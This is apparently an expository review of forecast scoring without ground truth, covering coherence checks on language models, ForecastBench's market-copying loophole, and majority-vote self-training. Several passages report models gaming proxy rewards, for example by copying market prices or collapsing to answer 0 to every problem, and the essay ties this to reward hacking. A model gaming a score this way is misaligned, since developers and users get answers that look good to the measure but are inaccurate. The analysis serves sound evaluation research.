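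Prizes for accuracy did come out ahead on a second measure, by −0.61 to −0.51 (p = 0.03). Participants had given five numbers for each quantity, from one the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below to one it had a 95% chance of falling below. The measure adds up the squared distances of all five from the outcome. It is hard to interpret because a forecaster would do best on it by giving the same number five times, which would hide all her uncertainty.

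The comparison between groups is mainly evidence about incentives. It suggests that people work about as hard and as honestly for a prize based on a good panel as for one based on outcomes. The correlations with distance from the crowd matter more for a predictor with no stake in its score.

The panel in this experiment also had a reason to be accurate, because its own prizes depended on outcomes. But on questions that never resolve, each group of forecasters has only the other group to predict. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people who win a prize if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could agree on zero, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after careful modelling, and none of them could gain by changing her answer alone. If everyone knows that one of them always does the careful work, and that careful work leads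 to the same answer, only the careful answer remains an equilibrium. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the reverse, where good forecasters expect many weak ones in the tournament and so give the answer they think the weak ones will give.

A forecaster also has a reason to ignore evidence that she thinks the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues reply that large groups will miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. But people who use the same search engine don't have independent chances, so the real figure could be much higher.

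They then asked two groups of about a dozen strong forecasters to estimate how 13 American policies would affect COVID deaths. The two groups gave similar estimates. To check whether the estimates were also correct, Astral Codex Ten compared them with what seemed to be the best published study. The rankings looked roughly similar, but according to the post, even a perfect match would prove little, because the forecasters might have found the same study.

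### Coherence and accuracy in language models

People whose probability judgments are more coherent also tend to be more accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite one study that found a correlation of 0.68 between coherence errors and errors of fact. In another, accuracy had a correlation of 0.50 with scores on an 18-question coherence test and 0.39 with scores on a 9-question version. Atanasov and Himmelstein couldn't check this in the Good Judgment data because the website required each person's probabilities to add up to 100%.

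Paleka and colleagues looked for the same relationship in language models. To calculate a trader's guaranteed profit, they treat a model's probabilities as opening prices in a market. A trader can change the prices, and for each claim she receives the logarithm of the new probability of what happened minus the logarithm of the old one. Suppose a model gives 60% to a claim and 60% to its negation, and the trader moves both to 50%. If the claim is true, she loses 0.182 on the claim, which is log(0.5/0.6), and gains 0.223 on the negation, which is log(0.5/0.4). If the claim is false, the gain and loss change places. She makes 0.041 either way, and no other prices guarantee her more. For answers $a$ and $b$ to a claim and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

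$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

This measure is zero when the two answers add up to 100%. It is 0.010 for answers of 50% and 60%, and 0.057 for answers of 89% and 1%, although both sums are ten points away from 100%. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, where the same change in probability is a larger change in the odds.

The researchers tested 15 forecasters built from eight 2024 language models, some of which wrote out their reasoning first. They used 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 questions based on news articles. They left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, since including them would have made the correlations look stronger. A positive number in the table means less coherent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

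| Check | Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a claim doesn't change its probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | A claim is no likelier than what it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "A and B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "A or B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
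| And-or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A equals the weighted average of "A if B" and "A if not B" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks had high correlations on both sets of questions. The correlation for the negation check, the simplest, changed sign between the two sets. The results also depend on the measure of violation used. With a second measure, based on how far the answers deviate beyond ordinary sampling noise, the overall correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.66, and the correlation for the expected-evidence check rose from 0.20 to 0.77 on the platform questions.

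If incoherence caused inaccuracy, making a model more coherent should make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. For each question, they also asked the model a related one, such as its negation, and then replaced the original answer with the price to which the trader would move it. They repeated this up to four times. The table shows results for news questions after four rounds, or four related questions for expected evidence.

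| Repair | Violation of the repaired check | Violation of the conditional check | Average violation, all checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Repairing negation nearly eliminated violations of the negation check, but accuracy got worse and violations of the conditional check doubled. The other two repairs improved accuracy slightly. The paraphrase repair in effect averages a model's answers to two wordings of a question, so it may help by reducing noise. Paleka and colleagues describe the runs as preliminary and conclude that the repairs didn't reliably improve accuracy or results on the other checks.

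The repair can make an individual answer less accurate. Predd and colleagues proved that every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty, but their theorem concerns the total penalty for all the answers. Suppose a model gives 80% to a true claim and 60% to its negation. The repair changes these to 62% and 38%. The total Brier penalty falls from 0.40 to 0.29, but the penalty on the claim rises from 0.04 to 0.14. If a model is worse at answering negated questions, the repair will spread those errors to its answers to the original questions.

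Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 newer models on a narrower task. For each of 100 pairs of a share and a date in late 2025, the models saw the share's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and gave probabilities for 14 statements about the next day's return. They assessed each statement in a separate session. The profit that a trader could guarantee ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least coherent. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

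Coherence also separated the models more clearly than accuracy did. Of the 105 possible pairs, 101 differed significantly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. This does not show that coherence is the better test, because coherence scores help rank models by accuracy only to the extent that the two are correlated. Most pairs were too close in accuracy to check whether the more coherent model was also the more accurate one.

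The task itself may have strengthened the correlation. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only how often they fall in each range would have a Brier score of about 0.205. The models' scores lie on both sides of this figure, so there was probably little to know beyond those frequencies, and the models probably lost accuracy mainly by giving erratic numbers, which coherence checks are good at finding. The correlation could be much weaker on questions where forecasters differ more in knowledge.

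Some of the models' training data may also have included the actual returns. A model that reproduced them would be both accurate and coherent, which would raise the correlation for a reason that doesn't apply to future events. Withholding the share's name makes a model less likely to do this.

Coherence also depended on how the request was worded. In further tests with the most coherent model, irrelevant remarks in the request could make its answers about ten times as incoherent. Asking for all 14 probabilities at once removed almost all the incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar say they haven't shown that the models would rank in the same order under other conditions.

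### What a correlation across models shows

With 15 independent forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.16 and 0.86. Paleka and colleagues excluded some of the 15 forecasters they tested, and the forecasters weren't independent, since several used the same model. The highest of 20 correlations is also probably partly luck, although the conditional check is more credible than the others because it did well on both sets of questions.

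General capability could explain both coherence and accuracy. If it correlated at 0.8 with each, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.64 between them. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They report that error rates on a standard general-knowledge exam, which involves no forecasting, had correlations with the Brier score of 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions. The correlations for the ten coherence checks together were only a little higher, at 0.62 and 0.49.

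This matters less to someone who only wants to rank models, since a score that merely reflects capability can still rank them well. But evaluators often have to choose between models of similar capability, where the score is less reliable. Suppose the correlation is 0.62 in a broad group. In a narrower group where the standard deviation of coherence is half as large, the correlation would be only about 0.37 if the relationship were otherwise the same.

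Ranking models is also a different task from identifying one model's wrong answers. A model's exam score helps with the first task but not the second, because it is the same for every answer. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) therefore looked at individual answers from seven recent models. The questions included enough information to calculate the correct probability, so luck in the outcomes didn't affect the results.

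In one example, several sources of varying reliability report on whether a textile plant will close. The model must estimate the chance of closure, the chance that a newspaper called the Gazette is a careful source, and the chance of closure if the Gazette is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers are 30.7%, 25.8%, 11.4% and 37.4%. They fit together, because

$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307.$$

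Potash asked for each number separately and compared the model's direct answer about closure with the answer implied by its other numbers. In every model, the direct answer tended to be less accurate when the gap between the two was larger, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Differences in capability between models can't explain this, since each correlation comes from a single model, but harder questions might produce both larger gaps and larger errors. Part of the relationship is automatic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

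A gap between the two estimates doesn't show which one is wrong. When the gap was large, the implied answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Always using the implied answer would therefore improve accuracy in most of these cases for Gemini but reduce it in most of them for Claude.

Across the seven models, Potash's figures give a rank correlation of about 0.85 between average gap and average error, but that hides a large exception. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, yet Gemini's average error was nearly 80% larger. (Some of the questions used words such as "usually" instead of numbers, so part of the error reflects how a model interprets such words.)

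The check can also detect less in a more coherent model. GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest average gap of the seven models, and only 2 of its 130 answers exceeded Potash's threshold for incoherence. Those two account for less than 3% of its total error.

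## Why does training on the score bring the incentive question back?

Atanasov and Himmelstein compared people's distance from the crowd with their accuracy using forecasts that already existed, and nobody changed those forecasts in response to the result. A developer with a promising score will usually want to use it to get a better model. She may score several finished models and release the best one, or she may train a model on the score, adjusting it thousands of times so that its answers score better. A correlation measured beforehand is a fairly good reason to choose among finished models by their scores, but a poor reason to train on the score.

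### Choosing among finished models

Suppose that scores and accuracy are jointly normal across models (both follow bell curves and are linearly related), with a correlation of 0.85. A model whose score is one standard deviation above average is then, on average, 0.85 standard deviations above average in accuracy. The best score among ten models is typically about 1.54 standard deviations above average, so the expected accuracy of the model with that score is 0.85 × 1.54, or about 1.3 standard deviations above average. Choosing by accuracy itself would give 1.54. With 1,000 models, choosing by score gives about 2.8, and on these assumptions a larger search always raises the chosen model's expected accuracy.

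The assumptions are least reliable for the highest-scoring models, which a bigger search is more likely to select. Suppose one model in a thousand looks up the crowd's forecast and repeats it, and so gets a perfect score for distance from the crowd. A developer choosing among ten models has a 1% chance of having such a model in her group and therefore picking it. With 1,000 models, the chance is 63%. Such models barely affect the correlation in the whole population, but a large search would usually select one.

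Choosing the top scorer can go wrong even when outcomes are known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a set of questions about 2025 whose answers mostly depend on who wins the 2024 presidential election. If they depended on nothing else and each party had an even chance, eight models that answered 50% to everything would each get a Brier score of 0.25. If a ninth model were certain that the Republicans would win and a tenth were certain that the Democrats would, one would get a perfect 0 and the other the worst possible score of 1. An overconfident model would therefore come first, although its expected score before the election was 0.5. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he had deliberately chosen his answers to maximise his chance of winning. The two overconfident models have no such plan, but choosing the top scorer still favours them. Testing over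 several separate periods helps, because an overconfident model is rarely lucky in all of them.

### What training does to a forecast

Selecting a model by its score only picks among models that already exist. Training on the score keeps changing the model in whatever direction improves the score, and it produces models outside the population in which the correlation was measured.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a common training method in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. For each question, a language model wrote eight answers, each ending in a probability. The training program scored all eight, then made the model more likely to give the answers with above-average scores and less likely to give the others. Turtel and colleagues scored the answers against outcomes, but a developer could use the same procedure with any score.

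Suppose a model gives four answers to a question, the crowd's forecast is 62%, and the event later happens. The table scores each answer by its squared distance from either the outcome or the crowd's forecast, and shows how far each score is above or below the average of the four.

| Answer | Scored against the outcome | Scored against the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.255 | −0.065 |
| 50% | −0.015 | +0.023 |
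| 60% | +0.075 | +0.037 |
| 80% | +0.195 | +0.005 |

Training on the outcome pushes this model toward 80%, while training on the crowd pushes it toward 60%. This doesn't require the model to know how it is scored, to know that there is a crowd, or to intend to game the score.

A single outcome can mislead, since an event with a 10% chance sometimes happens. What matters is where training leads over many questions. Let $x$ be everything the model has to go on for a question, including what it learned earlier, and let $f(x)$ be its forecast. If the penalty is squared distance from the outcome $Y$, its expected value given $x$ is

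$$E[(f(x)-Y)^2 \mid x] = (f(x)-E[Y\mid x])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x).$$

The forecast affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when $f(x) = E[Y\mid x]$. That is the true probability of the event given what the model knows. If the penalty is squared distance from a crowd forecast $c$, the same algebra applies with $c$ in place of $Y$, and the best forecast is

$$f(x) = E[c\mid x],$$

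the model's best prediction of what the crowd will say. The two answers agree only if the crowd is right on average given what the model knows.

That condition can hold, for example, when the crowd is calibrated and has all the model's information and more. Suppose the model can't distinguish two equally common kinds of question, while the crowd correctly gives 90% to one kind and 50% to the other. A model trained on the crowd's forecasts learns to predict 70%, which is the right forecast for someone who can't tell the two kinds apart. It also learns this from fewer questions than it would need with outcomes, because the crowd's forecasts vary less than zeros and ones do.

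The condition fails when the model has information that the crowd's forecast doesn't fully reflect. In the earlier example, a coin comes up heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and each member of the crowd has privately seen one flip. When the coin favours heads, the crowd's average forecast is about 61%. If the model has information showing which way the coin leans, training on outcomes would teach it to forecast 80%, as it should, but training on the crowd's average would teach it to forecast 61%. Its expected Brier score would then be about 0.197 instead of 0.16, and more data wouldn't help, because the model would only learn to reproduce the 61% more exactly.

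Whether this training harms the model depends on where the model starts. If it starts by answering 50% to everything, its Brier score is 0.25, and moving to the crowd's answer improves it. A developer who checks accuracy early in training may therefore see it rise with the training score and conclude that the score is safe to train on. If the model already answers 80% at the start, the same training makes it worse from the first step.

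It also isn't enough for the crowd to be right on average over all questions. A crowd that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, but a model trained to match it would unlearn how to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

### When the model can see the crowd: ForecastBench

If the model can see the crowd's forecast, then $E[c\mid x]$ is $c$, and the model gets the best expected score by copying it. ForecastBench's original rules had this property because they scored unresolved market questions by distance from the crowd forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that a system can trivially match this standard by finding the relevant market and repeating its current forecast. If the crowd stays at 62%, that system has a penalty of zero, while a forecaster who knew the event would happen and said 100% would have a penalty of 0.144 until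 it happened.

Waiting for market questions to resolve could take a long time. Some of those that *AIA Forecaster* (2025) took from the benchmark resolve as late as December 2050. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that about 100 of the roughly 250 market questions in each round had resolved after five months.

The rules have since changed. In August 2026, a pseudonymous analyst examined the benchmark's scoring code and data in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) and reproduced a published market score from resolved questions alone, which implies that unresolved ones no longer count. For resolved market questions, the main leaderboard now subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's Brier score on the same questions. The forecaster can't influence the amount subtracted, so her best answer is again the true probability given what she knows, which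 now includes the market price.

Copying the market price is no longer the best possible strategy, but it still does well. The leaderboard gives entrants a price that is ten days old by the time forecasts are due. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger (2025), in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, report that GPT-4.5, then the best model on market questions, had largely copied these prices. Its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with them, and it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. Bastani and colleagues, who help run the benchmark, say that copying works because prediction markets are accurate, but that it reveals little about a model's own ability.

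Dominus calculated how many points copying is worth on the Brier Index, the scale that ForecastBench now uses. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines the index as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
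| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Median forecast of superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Best Cassi AI system | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than copying the price would have. ForecastBench's own models gained more than 16 points from seeing the price, but they would have done even better by submitting it unchanged.

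Some forecasters do seem to improve on the market price. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's system had become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Dominus tested whether 527 forecasters beat the market price on the day their forecasts were due. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters clearly did, and neither result is statistically significant after correcting for 527 tests. Dominus estimates that chance alone would produce about two such results. But others had singled out these two before Dominus ran the tests, so they weren't simply the luckiest of 527.

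### When the reference is trained too

A human crowd's answers don't change while the model learns, but developers often want to do without a crowd and compare the model with other copies of itself. If two copies, $f_1$ and $f_2$, see the same information and training penalises the squared distance between their answers, each copy does best by matching the other's answer. Any shared answer gives zero loss (the penalty that training is meant to reduce), whether it is the true probability, a shared misconception, or 50% for every question.

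The final predictions therefore depend on the initial ones. If one copy starts at 80% and the other at 40%, and they move toward each other at the same speed, they meet at 60% whether the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible. After that, the loss doesn't move either of them.

If the copies see different evidence, the result can be worse. Suppose each copy privately observes one flip of the coin above, so that the right forecast for a public flip is 68% after heads and 32% after tails. Now train each copy to predict what another copy says. A copy that saw heads knows there is a 68% chance that the other saw heads too, so its best prediction is

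$$0.68 \times 68\% + 0.32 \times 32\% \approx 56.5\%.$$

But training shifts the other copies' forecasts in the same way. In the next round, the others will forecast 56.5% or 43.5%, so the best prediction for a copy that saw heads falls to 52.3%, and a round later to 50.8%. The forecasts converge on 50%, and each copy learns to ignore its own evidence. The average squared distance between the copies' forecasts falls to almost zero, compared with about 0.041 for honest copies. The developer sees the loss fall steadily to zero while the Brier score worsens from about 0.22 to 0.25.

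In this example, only answers that don't depend on the evidence have zero loss. This outcome is the uninformative equilibrium of peer prediction, in which everyone always says "yes", but the copies reach it without anyone proposing to collude. The same weakness arises when the reference is the most common answer among one model's own samples, which some developers have used as a training reward.

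### Honesty as a property of the optimum

Once a developer trains a non-strategic predictor on a score, the score helps determine the predictor's answers. The predictor still needn't have goals, but training searches for high-scoring answers much as a strategic participant would.

The theorems about incentive compatibility apply to this search because they describe which reports score best. They hold whether a person finds the best forecast by thinking or a program finds it by adjusting numbers in a network. If a score depends on other forecasters and has a strict truthful equilibrium, honest copies would gain nothing from small changes in their answers, so training could stop there. If the score is the squared distance between the answers of copies with different evidence, honesty isn't an equilibrium, and training moves away from it.

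A developer who wants to train on a score has to ask which answers would get the best expected score, as well as how the score correlated with accuracy in the past. Xu and colleagues likewise argue that correlation with human ratings is no longer enough for a text score once people optimise for it. They connect this to reward hacking, in which a system learns to raise a measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

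A score that is safe for ranking can be unsafe for training, even when it uses outcomes. The Brier Index, the number shown on the leaderboard, puts forecasters in the same order as the Brier score when both are averages over the same questions. But a reader of Kučinskas and colleagues' post pointed out that, on a single question, the index depends only on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Scoring by absolute difference rewards false certainty, so if a developer used the index to reward each answer separately, training would teach the model to answer every question with 0% or 100%.

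The rest of the training procedure can also change which prediction is optimal. Many methods divide the scores in each group of answers by their standard deviation. With only two answers in a group, this gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, however close their scores are. Suppose the event has a 70% chance and the model's two answers are 70% and 90%. The 90% answer scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, so training favours it. Without the division, its Brier score is better than the 70% answer's by 0.08 when the event happens and worse by 0.32 when it doesn't, so it is worse by 0.04 on average. Turtel and colleagues left out this division to preserve the incentives of their scoring rules. For the same reason, they left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, which would have made training trade accuracy against similarity to that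 model.

### Rules with the same optimum can train different forecasters

A good optimum describes where unlimited training on unlimited data would lead. Turtel and colleagues tested how much it determines the result in practice. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B five times on 7,076 questions about news events, changing only the scoring rule. All five rules are strictly proper, so in theory they all reward the same forecasts. Two come from a family that lets the designer choose where errors are penalised most. One of these penalises errors mainly at low probabilities, and the other mainly near 50%.

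The table shows the results on 965 other questions. Discrimination here is the chance that the forecast was higher for an event that happened than for one that didn't.

| Rule used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
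| Weighted to low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Weighted near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rules improved the Brier score, but the rule weighted near 50% left most of the original miscalibration in place. It also led to answers about seven times as long as the spherical rule's.

The rules differ in how much they penalise the same mistake at different true probabilities. If a forecast is too high by 8 percentage points, the expected Brier score gets worse by 0.0064 whether the true probability is 2% or 50%. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected penalty is about four times as large at 2% as at 50%. A model with limited training will correct the most heavily penalised mistakes first, so the choice of rule affects which mistakes remain when training stops.

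Turtel and colleagues ran the main comparison only once per rule, so some of the differences may be due to chance. When they repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three different random starts, small differences in overall performance changed from run to run, but the two rules still produced different kinds of error. The model trained with the Brier rule used more relevant information, while the model trained with the logarithmic rule had less random variation in its forecasts.

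### Learning agents in peer prediction

A score based on peers' reports adds another difficulty, because it may have several equilibria and a good one is useful only if training reaches it. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) studied this for two agents who answer a long series of yes-or-no questions. In each round, an agent receives a private impression and can report it, report the opposite, or say "yes" or "no" regardless of it. The score is a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme that rewards agreement on the current question and deducts a point for matching the peer's report on the previous one.

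A learner can be competent without ending up honest. A common standard of competence is "no regret", meaning that in the long run the agent earns on average at least as much as it would have with the best single strategy. Feng and colleagues prove that for any scheme whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent rounds, some no-regret learners never settle on honesty. In the proof, the two agents choose a sequence of reports as soon as they learn the payment rule, and they follow it whatever their impressions.

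Feng and colleagues' positive result concerns simpler learners, whose choices depend only on how much each of the four strategies would have earned so far. Such a learner must treat the strategies alike at the start, never prefer a strategy that would have earned less, and almost always choose a strategy whose lead is large enough. A standard example chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the strategy's total earnings and $\beta$ sets how strongly the learner responds to them. Feng and colleagues prove that two such learners converge with probability one to both reporting their impressions or both reporting the opposite, provided that the agents' impressions are positively correlated and the questions are similar and independent.

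Suppose half of the correct answers are "yes" and each agent's impression is independently right 80% of the time. If the peer is honest in a share $h$ of rounds, reports the opposite in a share $k$, and otherwise ignores its impression, honesty earns an average of

$$0.18\,(h-k)$$

per round. Reporting the opposite earns the same amount with the sign reversed, and always giving the same answer earns zero. If the peer is honest more often than it is reversed, honesty builds up a lead, which makes the agent more honest, which in turn raises the reward for the peer's honesty. If reversal gets ahead early, it can take over in the same way. Feng and colleagues count both endings as success, because the reports alone can't distinguish them.

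A network in training has many more options than these four. Feng and colleagues' agents are given their impressions and learn only how to report them, whereas a network also learns which features of a question to respond to. Two copies could therefore learn to agree by responding to something easy to detect but irrelevant to the answer, such as the question's wording. The scheme rewards this agreement as long as the wording varies from question to question, and the convergence theorem doesn't cover this case.

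## What happened when language models were trained to agree with themselves?

Since 2025, several teams have trained language models with a reward that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. The model answers the same problem many times, and the training program finds the most common answer. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model answers a problem 32 times, and its most common answer is "12", which it gives fourteen times, followed by "15", which it gives ten times. The fourteen matching answers get the reward, and the next update makes the model more likely to answer "12". This majority-vote reward is a score without ground truth because it compares each answer with the model's own consensus.

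Developers are interested in training models to agree with themselves because correct answers are expensive to obtain, and unavailable for problems that no expert can solve. Rewarding agreement also has some statistical validity at first, because a model's most common answer to a mathematics problem tends to be right more often than a single answer.

Most of the experiments use mathematics problems with known answers, which forecasts about the next century don't have. The researchers hide these answers from the training program and use them only to measure accuracy, so they can track it alongside the reward. They can also train a second copy of the model on the correct answers for comparison.

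### What the reward does to a single problem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the effect of the reward on one problem. They assume that training also penalises the model for moving away from where it stood at the start of each round, and that each round continues until the model has the best possible balance of reward and penalty. If a share $p$ of the model's answers match the majority at the start of a round, the share at the end is

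$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the odds grow by a factor of about 2.7. An answer that the model gives 40% of the time rises to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three.

The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time, training reduces the right answer's share to 21%, then 10%, then 4%. He et al. call this effect sharpening, because training exaggerates whatever preference the model already had.

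Real training makes one small update per round, so it moves only part of the way. He and colleagues' theorem says that the majority answer's share still converges to 100%, provided that the majority answer never changes and every update raises its share. (Strictly, the updates also mustn't shrink too quickly.)

Taking more samples doesn't help if the model's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this bias from the noise of having few samples. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. The right answer wins a majority vote about 27% of the time with nine samples, but only about 2% of the time with 101. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with problem difficulty,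 so they are most common where help would be most useful.

He et al. looked for sharpening by training a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. Instead of the majority vote, they used a related reward that favours answers to which the model assigns high probability. On 22 of the problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. On the other three, it changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct.

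### What sharpening does to a forecast

Sharpening helps on a mathematics problem if the model's most common answer is right, because a model that always gives the right answer is better than one that gives it 40% of the time. Forecasting is different because a good forecaster should often remain unsure.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a forecasting question 60% of the time, and we use this frequency as its forecast. With $\beta = 1$, three rounds of training raise the frequency to 80%, 92% and 97%. If such events happen 60% of the time, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to about 0.38, and it approaches 0.40 with further training. The model was calibrated before training but now does worse than forecasting 50% every time, even though the majority answer was the more likely one.

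The effect is different if the model writes out a probability and the vote is taken over those numbers. Suppose five answers to a question are 30%, 30%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Training then pushes the model toward 30%, because it is the only number that appears twice, even though the average is 54%. This doesn't necessarily produce extreme forecasts, but it discards most of the information in the samples.

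Rewards based on correct answers can also make a model overconfident. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model maximizes its expected reward by always giving the answer it rates most probable. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training of this kind raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and worsened its calibration. Developers can fix this by using a proper scoring rule instead, provided they have the outcomes. With only the votes, they can score confidence only against the model's own answers.

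The vote can at least give a graded target. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compared training a model to state its confidence using the all-or-nothing result of the vote with training it using the share of samples that gave the same answer. Training on the share led to lower calibration error in most cases. But if a model repeats a misconception in 90% of its samples, this method teaches it to be 90% confident in that misconception.

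### Rising accuracy, then collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training in mathematics, to agree with itself. They repeated the experiment with three sets of training problems and measured accuracy on separate competition problems. With each set, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. With the two smaller sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a copy trained on the correct answers.

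On the largest set, which had 17,398 problems, the gains didn't last. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, at about three quarters of the final accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. It then collapsed, just as the majority-vote reward jumped. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Training longer on one of the smaller sets led to a similar collapse.

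Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can earn the highest possible reward by giving the same answer to every problem. At about the same time, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could earn the majority-vote reward by answering "0" to all mathematics problems.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science problems, rewarding it for matching the majority vote among its own answers. Its accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846, the model was giving 0 as its final answer to every problem. In one case, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and then answered 0. It could still solve the problem, but training had taught it not to report the result. Among the models they tested, only one, which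 had extra training in mathematics, held up under the majority-vote reward.

He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems and varied the number of answers per problem, the number of problems per update, the randomness of the answers and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Early in training, rewarding the majority answer worked at least as well as rewarding the correct one. But accuracy eventually fell under nearly all settings, and even the most stable combination collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems.

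Four other rewards based on the model's own confidence also failed, in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of the text made the answers too short, and rewarding low uncertainty at each word made them repetitive. The majority vote was one of the two rewards that degraded most slowly.

*From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a less dramatic failure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, where its accuracy started at 7.5%. Agreement rose much faster under the majority vote than under the correct answers, but accuracy levelled off after about 125 steps, reaching 22%, compared with 63% under the correct answers. That gap exaggerates the weakness of the vote, because a model trained and tested on the same problems can memorise the correct answers.

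Rising overall accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. According to *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the majority answer to some problems changes from correct to incorrect early in training, while larger gains on problems the model could already solve keep the average rising. A developer who checks only the average will notice these losses late.

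Sharpening alone doesn't explain these collapses. The theorem treats each problem separately and predicts that the model will settle on its initial majority answer to each, so the share of problems with a correct majority would not change. But when He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of rewards that agreed with the correct answers fell almost to zero within 200 steps. A model that answers 0 to everything no longer gives the initial majority answers that were right, so what it learns from one problem must change its answers to others.

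### Why wrong votes can still teach the right lesson

Learning that spreads between problems can also help. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this spread explains why the majority-vote reward works as well as it does, even when many of the votes are wrong.

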